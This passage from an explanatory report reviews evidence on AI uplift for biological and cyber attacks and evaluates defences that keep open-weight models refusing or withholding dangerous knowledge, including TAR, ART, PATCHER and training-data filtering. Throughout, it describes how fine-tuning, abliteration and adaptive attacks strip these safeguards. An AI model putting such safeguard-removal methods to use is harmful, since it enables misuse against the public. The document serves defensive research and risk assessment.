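Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether the advantage carries over to physical work. Active Site, a non-profit, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups attended four-hour laboratory sessions and, without being taught the techniques, attempted five tasks that model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally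 block dangerous biology questions, so the first group's access was more like that of someone with a stripped model than that of an ordinary customer.

The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with AI managed it, and so did five people without it.

| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting score (Zhang and colleagues) | 27.7% | 5.1% |
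| Completed the cell culture task (Hong and colleagues) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed all three core laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 5.2% | 6.6% |

This result surprised the specialists. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey that asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the outcome. The respondents forecast that 27% of the people with AI and 12% of those without it would finish the core tasks.

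The trial can't rule out that AI helped, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a slight hindrance and more than a doubling. People with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages that the team tracked. AI most likely gave a modest benefit, and the trial is fairly good evidence against a very large one from the models of that time.

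Part of the difference between the two trials arises because a written question usually tests one step, while a laboratory project needs every step to work. Suppose, hypothetically, that a project has six independent steps and a novice has a 60% chance of completing each. The novice then has a 4.7% chance of finishing the project. If a model raises the chance at one step to 75%, the overall chance rises only to 5.8%. If it raises the chance at all six steps to 70%, the overall chance rises to 11.8%. A model can therefore help noticeably at several steps while few projects are finished.

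Bad advice also played a part. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' conversations and notebooks for SecureBio and RAND. They focused on choosing the right pieces of DNA from a list, a step that needs no manual skill. Hong and colleagues had recorded that 56 of the 60 people with AI who reached this step requested the right materials. But many had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones, and others chose the wrong method. Only 29 had a workable plan for their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part may therefore have been as high as 41%, roughly double what the original figures implied.

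Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. This matters for open releases because the best open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, and anyone can now download a model considerably stronger than those in either trial.

Researchers disagree about how much of the remaining barrier is manual skill. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that people lump together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. They estimate that basic techniques take days to learn with supervision or weeks without, while learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They believe the simplest routes to harm need only the basic skills. The laboratory trial partly supports them, since more than half of the people without AI completed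 the cell culture task, which many had expected to depend on personal teaching. But about 94% of all participants failed to complete the whole sequence, even with a fully equipped laboratory. A real attacker would also have to find the materials and set up a workspace.

Experienced people may gain more than novices, because they can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question. The laboratory trial could not test this. One of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, says that it covered only one threat model and that studies of expert teams will be much harder to run. The article proposes running large trials about twice a year and tightening the safeguards on closed models if the results are bad, but acknowledges that this plan fails for irreversible releases. Developers of open-weight models therefore have to allow, before release,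 for users who become more skilled and for software that makes the model more useful.

Cyberattacks require no laboratory work, so text-based tests should be a better guide to them. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial for AISI, run between September 2025 and January 2026, in which 157 people attempted hacking challenges with or without AI. The design separates participants by skill, which developers need to estimate uplift for each class of attacker.

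### Adding up the expected harm

A simple sum combines the number of attackers, the help they get and the damage they do:

**expected added harm = attempts × added chance of success × harm per success**

Attempts are the number of attacks that a class of attackers would try in a given period, such as a year. The added chance of success is the uplift from the new release over anything the attackers could already use, so the result measures marginal risk. Harm can be measured in deaths, dollars or any other unit, as long as the unit is the same for every class. The inputs in the table below are all invented, and one unit of harm is the damage from one successful crude attack.

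| Class | Attempts | Added chance of success | Harm per success | Expected added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive attackers | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 1 |
| Informed attackers | 20 | 2% | 10 | 4 |
| State-level adversaries | 2 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 2 |

In this example, almost all the attackers are naive, but they add the least harm because they can't get past the safeguards and the model barely helps them. The two states could do enormous damage, but they gain little from the model because they could train their own. Informed attackers add the most harm because they can remove the safeguards and use the answers.

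Now suppose that one informed person uploads a stripped copy, which raises the naive attackers' added chance of success from 0.1% to 2%. Their figure becomes 1,000 × 2% × 1 = 20. The total for all three classes rises from 7 to 26, and the naive attackers' share of it rises from one-seventh to more than three-quarters. Their figure exceeds the informed attackers' once their added chance passes 0.4%.

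A safeguard that fails against every informed attacker could therefore still be very valuable. If it kept the naive attackers at 0.1%, it would prevent 19 of the 26 units of harm. But people share stripped copies, so it could do this only if informed people found it hard to make a good copy or if the copy were of little use to a beginner.

The formula leaves out attacks that a release may inspire and that nobody would otherwise have tried. For those attacks, the whole chance of success counts as added risk. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, allow for this in a more detailed calculation. For each of nine types of cyberattack, they multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per attack, first without AI and then with it. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated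 the effect of AI for one type, and the team also used language models as simulated experts to produce estimates at scale.

AI increased the estimated harm in seven of the nine cases. It didn't consistently help low-level attackers more than high-level ones, or the reverse, so a developer can't assume that the weakest attackers always gain the most. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage they would do, than about the chances of success. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Such a model is useful for finding which inputs people disagree about.

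### Crude attacks or rare catastrophes

Analysts who study terrorism mostly expect AI to make ordinary attacks somewhat more common or more deadly. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that extremists will use AI opportunistically as it becomes part of everyday software, with "cumulative rather than revolutionary" results. It considers propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. War on the Rocks (2026), a national security publication, argues that this smaller-scale violence gets too little attention because security experts tend to focus on rival states, and AI companies have their own reasons to emphasize those states too. It expects freely available open models to drive many of these smaller risks.

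Brobst thinks better information alone could make conventional attacks much deadlier, because incompetence and poor logistics are major reasons plots fail. He compares the Boston Marathon bombing, which killed 5 people, with the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168, and the San Bernardino attack, which killed 14, with the 2015 Paris attacks, which killed 130. He attributes most of the gap within each pair to differences in knowledge, planning and logistics. He probably overstates the role of information, since by his own account the Oklahoma City bombers drew partly on military training, which a model can't fully supply. But if better information closed even a small part of the gap across a large number of attacks, many more people would die.

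Others worry more about a single attack that could kill far more people. In an essay quoted by Transformer, Amodei warns that powerful AI gives intelligence to "malicious (but otherwise average) people". He expects that if many such people had an easy way to kill millions, one of them would eventually use it. Like the terrorism analysts, he is concerned with naive attackers, but he assumes that each successful attack would do far more harm. He adds that experts might also cause even greater destruction than they could before.

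The two sides find it hard to settle this because the answer depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody can measure. In the invented example, suppose that one of the 1,000 naive attackers wants to start a pandemic, which would do 1,000,000 units of harm, and that a new model adds a one-in-100,000 chance of success. This person alone adds 10 units of expected harm, more than all three classes combined in the original table. If the added chance is one in a million, the expected harm is 1 unit, and if it is one in 10,000, it is 100 units. No trial with 153 people can distinguish between chances that small.

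Analysts also have to list the possible catastrophes, since a sum can include only the events on the list. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is the main obstacle, because analysts have not anticipated many of the possible events. One response is to describe possible events in enough detail that later evidence can show the description to be wrong. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026) examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. It sets out two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur.

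The evidence is currently stronger for crude attacks. Stripped models are easy to get, people have already used AI in real attacks, and a conventional attack requires much less of its perpetrator than a biological one. The laboratory trial gives some reassurance about novices using mid-2025 models, but little about stronger models or more experienced users. A developer should therefore keep separate totals for ordinary and catastrophic harm. In a single total, one guess about a pandemic can outweigh everything known about fraud and bombings, or a confident estimate of common crimes can hide that nobody has examined the worst case.

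## Defences that try to keep the model refusing

Ordinary refusal training fails soon after someone tampers with a model's weights, so since 2024 researchers have tried to make refusals last longer. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes the aim as making the removal of refusals take an effort closer to full retraining than to a few steps of fine-tuning (small updates to the weights). No defence has come close to this in independent tests. One that achieved it would stop naive attackers and nearly all informed ones, because few organisations outside governments and large companies can retrain a capable model.

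### Training against a simulated attack

Most of these defences use adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model while training it. The developer repeats a cycle:

1. Copy the current model and fine-tune the copy on harmful examples, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how far the attacked copy now favours harmful answers over refusals.
3. Work out which change to the original weights would have left the attacked copy safer, and make a small change in that direction.
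4. Train on ordinary text as well, so that the model stays useful.

In a toy example, a model has a single weight and refuses harmful requests whenever that weight is above zero. The weight starts at 1, so an attack that lowers it by 3 leaves it at −2, and the model complies. If defensive training first raises the weight to 4, the same attack leaves it at 1, and the model still refuses.

An attacker who trains for twice as long as the developer simulated lowers the weight by 6 and defeats the defence. A real model has billions of weights, so the defence can also fail if an attacker moves them in a direction the developer never simulated.

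### How TAR works

The best-known example is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues presented it in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) as the first safeguard to withstand a wide range of fine-tuning attacks. They assumed an attacker with full access to the weights and enough computing power for 1,000 to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, but not for a significant fraction of the original pretraining. This covers many informed attackers but not states.

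TAR starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard and then strengthens it. In slightly simplified symbols, the developer looks for the weights θ that solve this problem:

**minimise λ₁ · E[S(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · R(θ)**

Here attack(θ) means the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over a set of such attacks. The penalty S is low when the attacked model still behaves safely. The penalty R is low when the model, before any attack, still predicts ordinary text well and keeps its internal activity close to what it was before this training. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each penalty counts. Raising λ₁ makes the model more resistant to attack but usually less capable.

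Each simulated attack lasts 64 steps, and tracing each starting weight's effect on the result through every step would take too much computing. As a shortcut, TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. It measures which direction would make the attacked weights safer, then moves the original weights in that direction.

The choice of S mattered a lot. An earlier method trained the model to maximise the attacker's error, but Tamirisa and colleagues found that this disrupted only the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker recovered. For dangerous knowledge, they instead rewarded the attacked model for spreading its predictions evenly over possible next words, which hindered the attacker throughout the simulated attack. For refusals, they rewarded the model for preferring a refusal to a harmful answer.

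### The original claim

Tamirisa and colleagues built one version of TAR to withhold weapons-related knowledge and another to preserve refusals. TAR is best known for the claim that it resists as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, which is based on the knowledge version. They tested that version with multiple-choice questions as a proxy for expert knowledge useful to weapons makers. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

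On the biology questions, an undefended Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters scored 70.5%. The TAR model averaged 31.3% after 28 fine-tuning attacks, while the best rival method in the comparison averaged 57.2%. TAR also lowered the score on unrelated subjects from 67.3% to 54.9%.

The refusal version was much less effective. After five fine-tuning attacks, harmful prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training. The model's conversation score also fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that even the knowledge version failed against the two attacks that trained only a small number of added parameters, a form of fine-tuning that needs less computing. This was a serious gap because someone with little computing power would choose that form first.

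### What happened when others repeated the tests

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested the knowledge version of TAR and another defence, RepNoise, mostly using the kinds of attack that each was claimed to resist. RepNoise is designed to turn a model's internal activity on harmful questions into noise.

The RepNoise paper reported that the defended model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The paper's code presented the examples in the same order every time. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran the attack five times. In two of the set-ups, the most successful run made the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one.

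They also repeated three of the original attacks on TAR. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these failed completely and that the third raised the biology score only to about 45%. They ran each attack five times, and the best run of each passed 60%, close to the undefended model's score. An attacker needs only one successful run, so reporting an average or a single unlucky run makes a defence look stronger than it is.

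Attacks also became more reliable when Qi and colleagues used a popular training program instead of the defenders' own code. One minor change to the training configuration made an attack that had sometimes failed succeed consistently. Part of TAR's protection had come from making the attacker's first few training steps unstable, and an attacker can avoid that instability.

When Qi and colleagues put the test questions in the model's normal chat format, the first public version of TAR scored above 45% without any attack, so it had kept much of the knowledge it seemed to have lost. Tamirisa and colleagues independently released a corrected version without this weakness. But the corrected model often gave garbled answers to harmless questions, such as what microbiology is. It scored 4.8% on school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the original model, and complied with general harmful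 requests more often than the original had.

These results don't prove that such defences are worthless. Qi and colleagues accept that they may make attacks harder for some attackers, and they recommend that developers limit their claims as makers of safes do. A safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood an expert with a specified set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover other tools or a longer attack, and a buyer can plan around that limit. A claim about a model should likewise state which modifications the developer tested and how hard the testers tried.

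Defences across the field show the same gap between their original tests and later ones. Casper and colleagues note that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but that the best result in tests by outsiders is resistance to several hundred steps. Part of the gap probably exists because a defence's inventors have less reason than outsiders to keep looking for an attack that works.

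### Testing 21 models in the same way

*TamperBench* made results easier to compare by testing 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering. These ranged from fine-tuning on harmless data to several attacks designed to remove refusals. For each combination of model and attack, an automated search tried 40 configurations and kept the most damaging one that left the model's general ability largely intact.

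The benchmark measures damage with StrongREJECT, which scores each response to a harmful request from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and more specific and convincing answers score higher. An average of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that the model answers 80% of harmful requests, and answers that score highly can still be wrong.

The second score comes from 560 questions in MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. An attack counted only if the model lost at most 10% of its original score, so a model that scored 50% before an attack had to score at least 45% afterwards. Without this rule, the search could pick a model that agreed to everything but was too damaged to give useful answers. When the search maximised harmfulness alone, one 8-billion-parameter model fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro.

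Even with this rule, at least one attack pushed every model above 0.74 on the harmfulness score. Undefended models of 7 to 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Most of the models were small, but shorter searches on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters produced scores of 0.86 to 0.93, so size alone doesn't appear to protect a model.

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 with published defences. TAR did best in the worst case, lowering the harmfulness score by 0.12, but its model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. The reduction is hard to interpret, because a less capable model also gives less convincing harmful answers. The researchers then applied seven defences to three models themselves. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful.

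The defences did better against a weakened attack with few steps and very little harmful data. Once tuned against this attack, a defence called Booster cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength version of the same kind of attack, every tuned defence still left a score of 0.82 or higher. These results suggest that the defences can protect against accidents and low-effort attempts. The 40-trial search, which imitates someone who keeps adjusting an attack until it works, defeated all of them.

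### Replies to cheaper attacks

Two 2026 papers, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav) and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, reported that safeguards built to resist fine-tuning can fail against methods that need no training. Kuo and colleagues attribute this to the harmful knowledge that such safeguards leave in the model.

Abliteration-resistant tuning (ART) is a defence against abliteration, which removes an internal signal that the model relies on to refuse. During training, ART simulates several versions of this edit, picks the most damaging one and updates the weights so that the edited model becomes worse at producing harmful text. It also trains the unedited model to give safe responses.

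ART cut the success rate of abliteration from 93% to 49% on a 1-billion-parameter model. Kuo and colleagues also tested ART against fine-tuning on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Safeguard on the 8-billion-parameter model | Success rate of fine-tuning | Success rate of abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 76.6% | 99% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65% |
| TAR and ART together | 43.0% | 67% |

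ART had no effect on fine-tuning attacks, which it had not simulated. Combining it with TAR helped against both attacks, but an attacker who could choose either attack would still succeed about two-thirds of the time. ART also made the smaller model refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none, although it reduced such refusals when added to a model that already had TAR. No combination of defences brought the success rate back down to its level before any attack.

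Other researchers have tried to make the refusal signal harder to find or remove. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) trains models to give longer refusals that include a neutral overview of the topic and a short ethical explanation, which spreads the signal over more of the answer. Three small models still refused more than 90% of harmful requests after abliteration. This result is much better than ART's, but it comes from the method's inventors. *INSEP* (2026) points out that they tested the defence only against the usual way of estimating the signal. An attacker who knows the signal has been spread out can look for it differently.

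In *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, Truong (2026) disguised the signal by replacing it with random substitutes. This raised the refusal score after abliteration by only 2.16 points on one model and by 14.70 points on another, but the second model lost more of its usefulness.

*INSEP* criticises most earlier defences for protecting refusal against the removal of one estimated signal while leaving harmful and harmless requests easy to tell apart inside the model. Its method reduces that difference during training, so the model must base its refusals on something the standard edit can't remove. This addresses the cause more directly, but it needs testing by people who have studied it and are trying to break it. According to Russinovich, Decoy Direction Optimization, an earlier defence that misleads the standard edit with a false signal, lets through 65% of attacks once the attacker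 adapts to it.

### Larger simulated attacks

Another approach is to simulate much longer attacks. TAR runs new simulated attacks for each update to the defence, which takes too much compute as the attacks get longer. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which runs one 300-step attack and records the total change to the weights. It then reuses that change for up to 1,000 defensive updates before simulating another attack.

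PATCHER trains the model to give safe answers both at its normal weights θ and at the attacked weights θ + δ, where δ is the weight change recorded from a simulated attack. This recorded change gradually goes out of date as the defence alters the model, but in the experiments this did limited harm for several hundred updates. Lengthening the simulated attack from 50 to 300 steps made the defence much stronger, and further increases helped less. Training took a little over twice as long as ordinary safety training, or about one and a half times as long when the attack and defence ran in parallel.

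The main test used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and an attack dataset made up mostly of harmless mathematics problems. The average rate of harmful answers across three benchmarks was about 51% with ordinary safety training and 21% with PATCHER.

The size of that advantage depends heavily on which AI model grades the answers. The figures above come from a single judge. When four other models graded the attacked models' answers, ordinary safety training looked much better. DeepSeek V4-Pro, for example, judged 21.6% of answers harmful with ordinary safety training and 16.9% with PATCHER. Every judge found fewer harmful answers with PATCHER, but the relative reduction was 22% to 27% with the four other judges, compared with 59% with the original one. A student who checked a sample by hand agreed with 74% to 81% of the original judge's verdicts that an answer was harmful, so some of the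 original figure is probably error.

PATCHER was also weaker when the attack differed from the one it had simulated. With harmful examples from an unfamiliar dataset, the attack succeeded 71.4% of the time on one benchmark, only slightly less often than the 76.1% against ordinary safety training. Larger datasets also weakened the defence. In the adaptive tests in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks*, an attacker who adjusted the training settings succeeded 64.4% of the time, compared with 79.9% against ordinary safety training.

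The same experiments give another reason to distrust any single result for TAR. In the main test, TAR did worse than ordinary safety training on all three benchmarks, with 91.2% against 56.0% on one of them. Kuo and colleagues had found that TAR reduced successful fine-tuning by 26 percentage points, and *TamperBench* found a small benefit on one model and none on two others. The teams used different models, training lengths and attacks, so the figures can't be averaged into an overall success rate, but they do show that a developer can't assume a defence's published score will hold for a new model.

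### Which attackers these defences delay

These defences most clearly help people who would otherwise damage a model's refusals by accident. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own customer records isn't trying to remove the safeguards, and even a modest defence may preserve more of them. A defence that defeats a ready-made removal tool would also stop a naive attacker who runs the tool once and then gives up.

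These defences delay an informed attacker, who can repeat a failed attempt, change the data or switch to another method. Independent testers defeated the defences in these same ways. The delay may still matter to someone with a deadline or very little computing power, but nobody has measured it for a large current model. It is negligible for a state-level adversary, which has its own specialists and models.

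A safeguard stops naive attackers only until one informed person strips it from the model and publishes the result. A low success rate per attacker therefore gives little protection when many people try. Suppose that 20 informed people try independently and each has a 10% chance of succeeding. The chance that they all fail is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so there is about an 88% chance that at least one succeeds.

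Popular models attract many such people, and Russinovich reports that abliterated versions of essentially every popular model appear within days of its release. Most of those models probably had only ordinary refusal training, so a well-defended one might last longer, but the developer can't know how much longer. A delay of a few weeks could give others time to patch software or prepare for misuse, but it can't justify a release that would be dangerous for years.

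A model stripped of its refusals may still be of little use if the developer also kept dangerous knowledge out of it, for instance by filtering its training data.

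## Defences that withhold or corrupt dangerous knowledge

An attacker who removes a model's refusals can extract only the knowledge the model contains. A developer can therefore keep dangerous material out of the training data, or train the model to give wrong answers once someone has tampered with it. Unlike defences that preserve refusals, these methods can still work after an attacker has removed the refusals. They are weakest when the attacker can get the correct facts elsewhere.

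### How filtering works

Filtering has to happen before or during pretraining, because knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it. A developer who wants a model that knows little about dangerous viruses, for example, would go through these stages:

1. Classify the documents in the training data by whether they cover the dangerous subject.
2. Remove the ones that do.
3. Train a model from scratch on the rest, and a second, otherwise identical model on everything.
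4. Attack the filtered model by fine-tuning it on the missing subject, and see how close it gets to the unfiltered one.

Few groups outside the large companies can afford the training runs. In the best-known public test, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, some with documents related to biological threats and some without. The work was a collaboration between the research group EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford.

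The filter had two stages to reduce the computing it needed. First, a keyword search flagged the pretraining documents that contained at least two technical terms from a list, which a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. This flagged 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A small classifier then processed only the flagged documents to identify the dangerous ones. Running the classifier took about 0.83% of the computing needed to train the model.

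For the main part of pretraining, though, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and removed everything the keywords had flagged, because they preferred losing harmless text to missing dangerous text. They used the classifier in only one version of the model, during a short final stage of training, where it cut the share of documents removed from 9.36% to 4.96%. A developer who wanted to keep more harmless biology would need to run it throughout training.

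### What the filtered models knew

The team measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option biology questions that experts consider a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. A model can beat chance on it without knowing any biology, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46% and random guessing should score 25%. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side.

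On the harder version, the filtered models scored at about chance. On the ordinary multiple-choice questions, they scored above chance but still below the unfiltered model. They showed no clear loss of general ability.

The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, which took roughly 17 hours on two data-centre processors. The filtered models improved but still performed well below the unfiltered model. AISI, whose researchers took part in the work, describes filtering as over ten times more effective against such attacks than defences added after training.

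Fine-tuning on harmless data didn't bring back the filtered knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, an alternative defence that scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous subjects. Filtering is therefore attractive for models that companies will adapt to their own work.

O'Brien and colleagues didn't consider 10,000 steps a large obstacle, since anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. One outside estimate put the computing cost at about $200. They thought good training data might be harder to get. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous collection would require rarer expertise. But nobody knows how much an attacker could achieve with a smaller or cheaper set.

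### Giving the model the missing text

An attacker may be able to supply the missing information in the prompt instead of retraining the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked the models each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract, so they could use information about a subject they had not learned.

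Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using text supplied to it. However, an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text defeated every defence tested.

In 2025 the team played down this weakness, arguing that an attacker who already has the right document can simply read it. That argument is reasonable for a chatbot that answers questions but weaker for an agent that can plan a project, write software and correct its own mistakes. In autumn 2026, lead author O'Brien (2026) wrote that he knows how to code and still gets enormous help from AI agents that run his experiments. He worried that the paper had "painted a too rosy picture" and concluded that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models.

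Filtering may still hinder people who don't know what to look for. One virology task in the trial by Zhang and colleagues suggests that a model helps novices mainly by finding the key paper. If so, a filtered model would help them less, though it might still find the paper if it had a search tool. Casper and colleagues suspect that a model without knowledge of a field would search it less effectively, as human non-experts do, but they knew of no direct test on large models.

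### Thousands of steps or hundreds

Casper and colleagues' 2026 assessment puts the best independently tested resistance at several hundred steps, far below the 10,000-step result. O'Brien and Casper worked on both papers, and both figures can be correct because they measure different things. The lower figure covers defences added after pretraining and tested by people who hadn't built them, while the higher one covers filtering tested by the team that built the filter. The higher figure had received less outside scrutiny.

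The number also depends on what the attacker has to achieve. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filtered medical documents out of the training data for models of up to 1 billion parameters, then measured how much medical text each model needed to predict unseen medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. The largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel.

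That is 3,000 times less text than O'Brien and colleagues used, and they did not close the gap. The models were smaller, the filters were different, and a model can probably learn to predict medical prose long before it can answer expert questions. A developer who says a filtered model "resists 10,000 steps" should therefore also say what the attacker was trying to recover and what data the attacker used.

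Filtering had little effect in gpt-oss, according to OpenAI's own risk study. It is hard to tell why because, according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, none of the developers that report filtering for safety have described their methods, how much data they removed or how much difference the filtering made. The filter may have missed many documents, or it may have been thorough and the model still learned the subject from what was left.

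O'Brien also found OpenAI's result hard to reconcile with Anthropic's positive one. Filtering probably works in some forms but not in others. Until developers publish more details, readers can infer little about how much dangerous knowledge a model contains from a company's statement that it "filtered the training data".

### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

Filtering works best on precise facts that appear in relatively few documents. A model is unlikely to guess an unusual laboratory finding, so removing the papers that report it leaves a gap in the model's knowledge. Casper and colleagues found that filtering whole areas of science or engineering gives more durable protection than filtering narrow topics within them. A narrow filter may leave enough related material to fill the gap.

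Unlike dangerous knowledge, a general willingness to help with harmful requests doesn't depend on any particular fact, and a few examples may be enough to teach it. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic content and found no consistent improvement in resistance to fine-tuning. Some earlier studies had found filtered models easier to jailbreak after safety training, possibly because a model needs some exposure to harmful text to recognise it.

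Cyber skills overlap heavily with ordinary programming. Someone who understands how a program handles memory can use that knowledge to fix a flaw or exploit it. A developer who removed all such knowledge from a model would have a poor coding assistant.

Moonshot found cyber material throughout the later stages of training for Kimi K3.1 Pro, both in documents and in the practice tasks it used for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success. It removed this material and kept general programming material, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

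On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, the filtered model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the safety measures. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* adds that the filtered model still outperformed its predecessor. It failed twice as often as the unfiltered version, but an attacker can usually try again. It also scored 81.0% before anyone had fine-tuned it for hacking.

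Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing weights that push cyber capability beyond the existing frontier. The filter may have achieved that, but the model clearly remains helpful to hackers.

Filtering scientific knowledge out of training data may also be less effective for larger models. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that larger models need fewer examples to learn something and are better at inferring missing knowledge from related subjects. K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, so a knowledge gap that persisted in those models may not persist in a model of its size.

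### Why removing information doesn't guarantee slow relearning

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) proved that a model with no information about a subject won't necessarily take a long time to learn it. Relearning speed depends on how the weights respond to training as well as on what they contain. Two models can give identical answers to every question and still learn at different speeds, because many different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour.

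One of their examples uses a model with a single weight, which is also its output. The weight starts at 0, and one harmful example trains it towards 1. If each training step covers half the remaining distance, the harmful example moves the weight to 0.5. Three harmless examples with a target of 0 then reduce it to 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625. The output is now close to 0, but its positive sign still shows that the harmful answer was 1 and not −1, so no information has been lost. The order of training does change the time needed to relearn, because an attacker now starts nearly twice as far from the target as if the harmful example had come last.

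Rosati and colleagues constructed the reverse case, a model that contains no information about the target but recovers it in a single training step.

They also retested the models from *Deep Ignorance*. They first made a change to the weights that took little compute and left the models' answers the same, then fine-tuned the models on questions from WMDP-Bio.

| Model | Accuracy on the training questions after 293 steps | Accuracy on unseen questions |
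|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original weights | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, original weights | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, changed weights | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, weights changed to slow learning | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The change let the filtered model catch up on the questions used for training. The reverse change made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the original filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance to tampering once this effect is taken into account.

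Their conclusion is stronger than the results support. On unseen questions, the changed filtered model still scored six points below the unfiltered one, although the difference is uncertain because each had only three runs. The attack was also much shorter than the original 10,000-step test and used different training material. The filtered model still knows less when it is released, but its slow relearning in one test doesn't establish the minimum training that every informed attacker would need.

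A developer can also try to slow relearning directly. Glarou and Jaggi combined filtering with active suppression. After every 50 ordinary pretraining steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. At 1 billion parameters, the model needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up, about 20 times as much as with filtering alone.

The advantage grew with model size, from about 3 times at 113 million parameters. Filtering alone did not become harder to undo over the same range. The suppressed model was slightly worse at biology, the closest harmless subject, but its general ability hardly changed. Twenty short novels' worth of text is still not much for someone who has a suitable collection. Rosati and colleagues' results are also a good reason to retest the method with other attacks.

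### Training a model to mislead attackers

Another idea is to give the model false knowledge, so that an attacker gets a wrong answer instead of none. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite biology documents to include errors, then mixed the rewritten documents into the last stage of training. This didn't help, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the tests. They suspect that even false documents taught the models enough about biology to guess better.

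In Fool's Gold, Russinovich instead makes the false answers appear only after an attack. The attack he simulates is abliteration. In simplified form, the first stage of training looks for weights θ that solve this problem:

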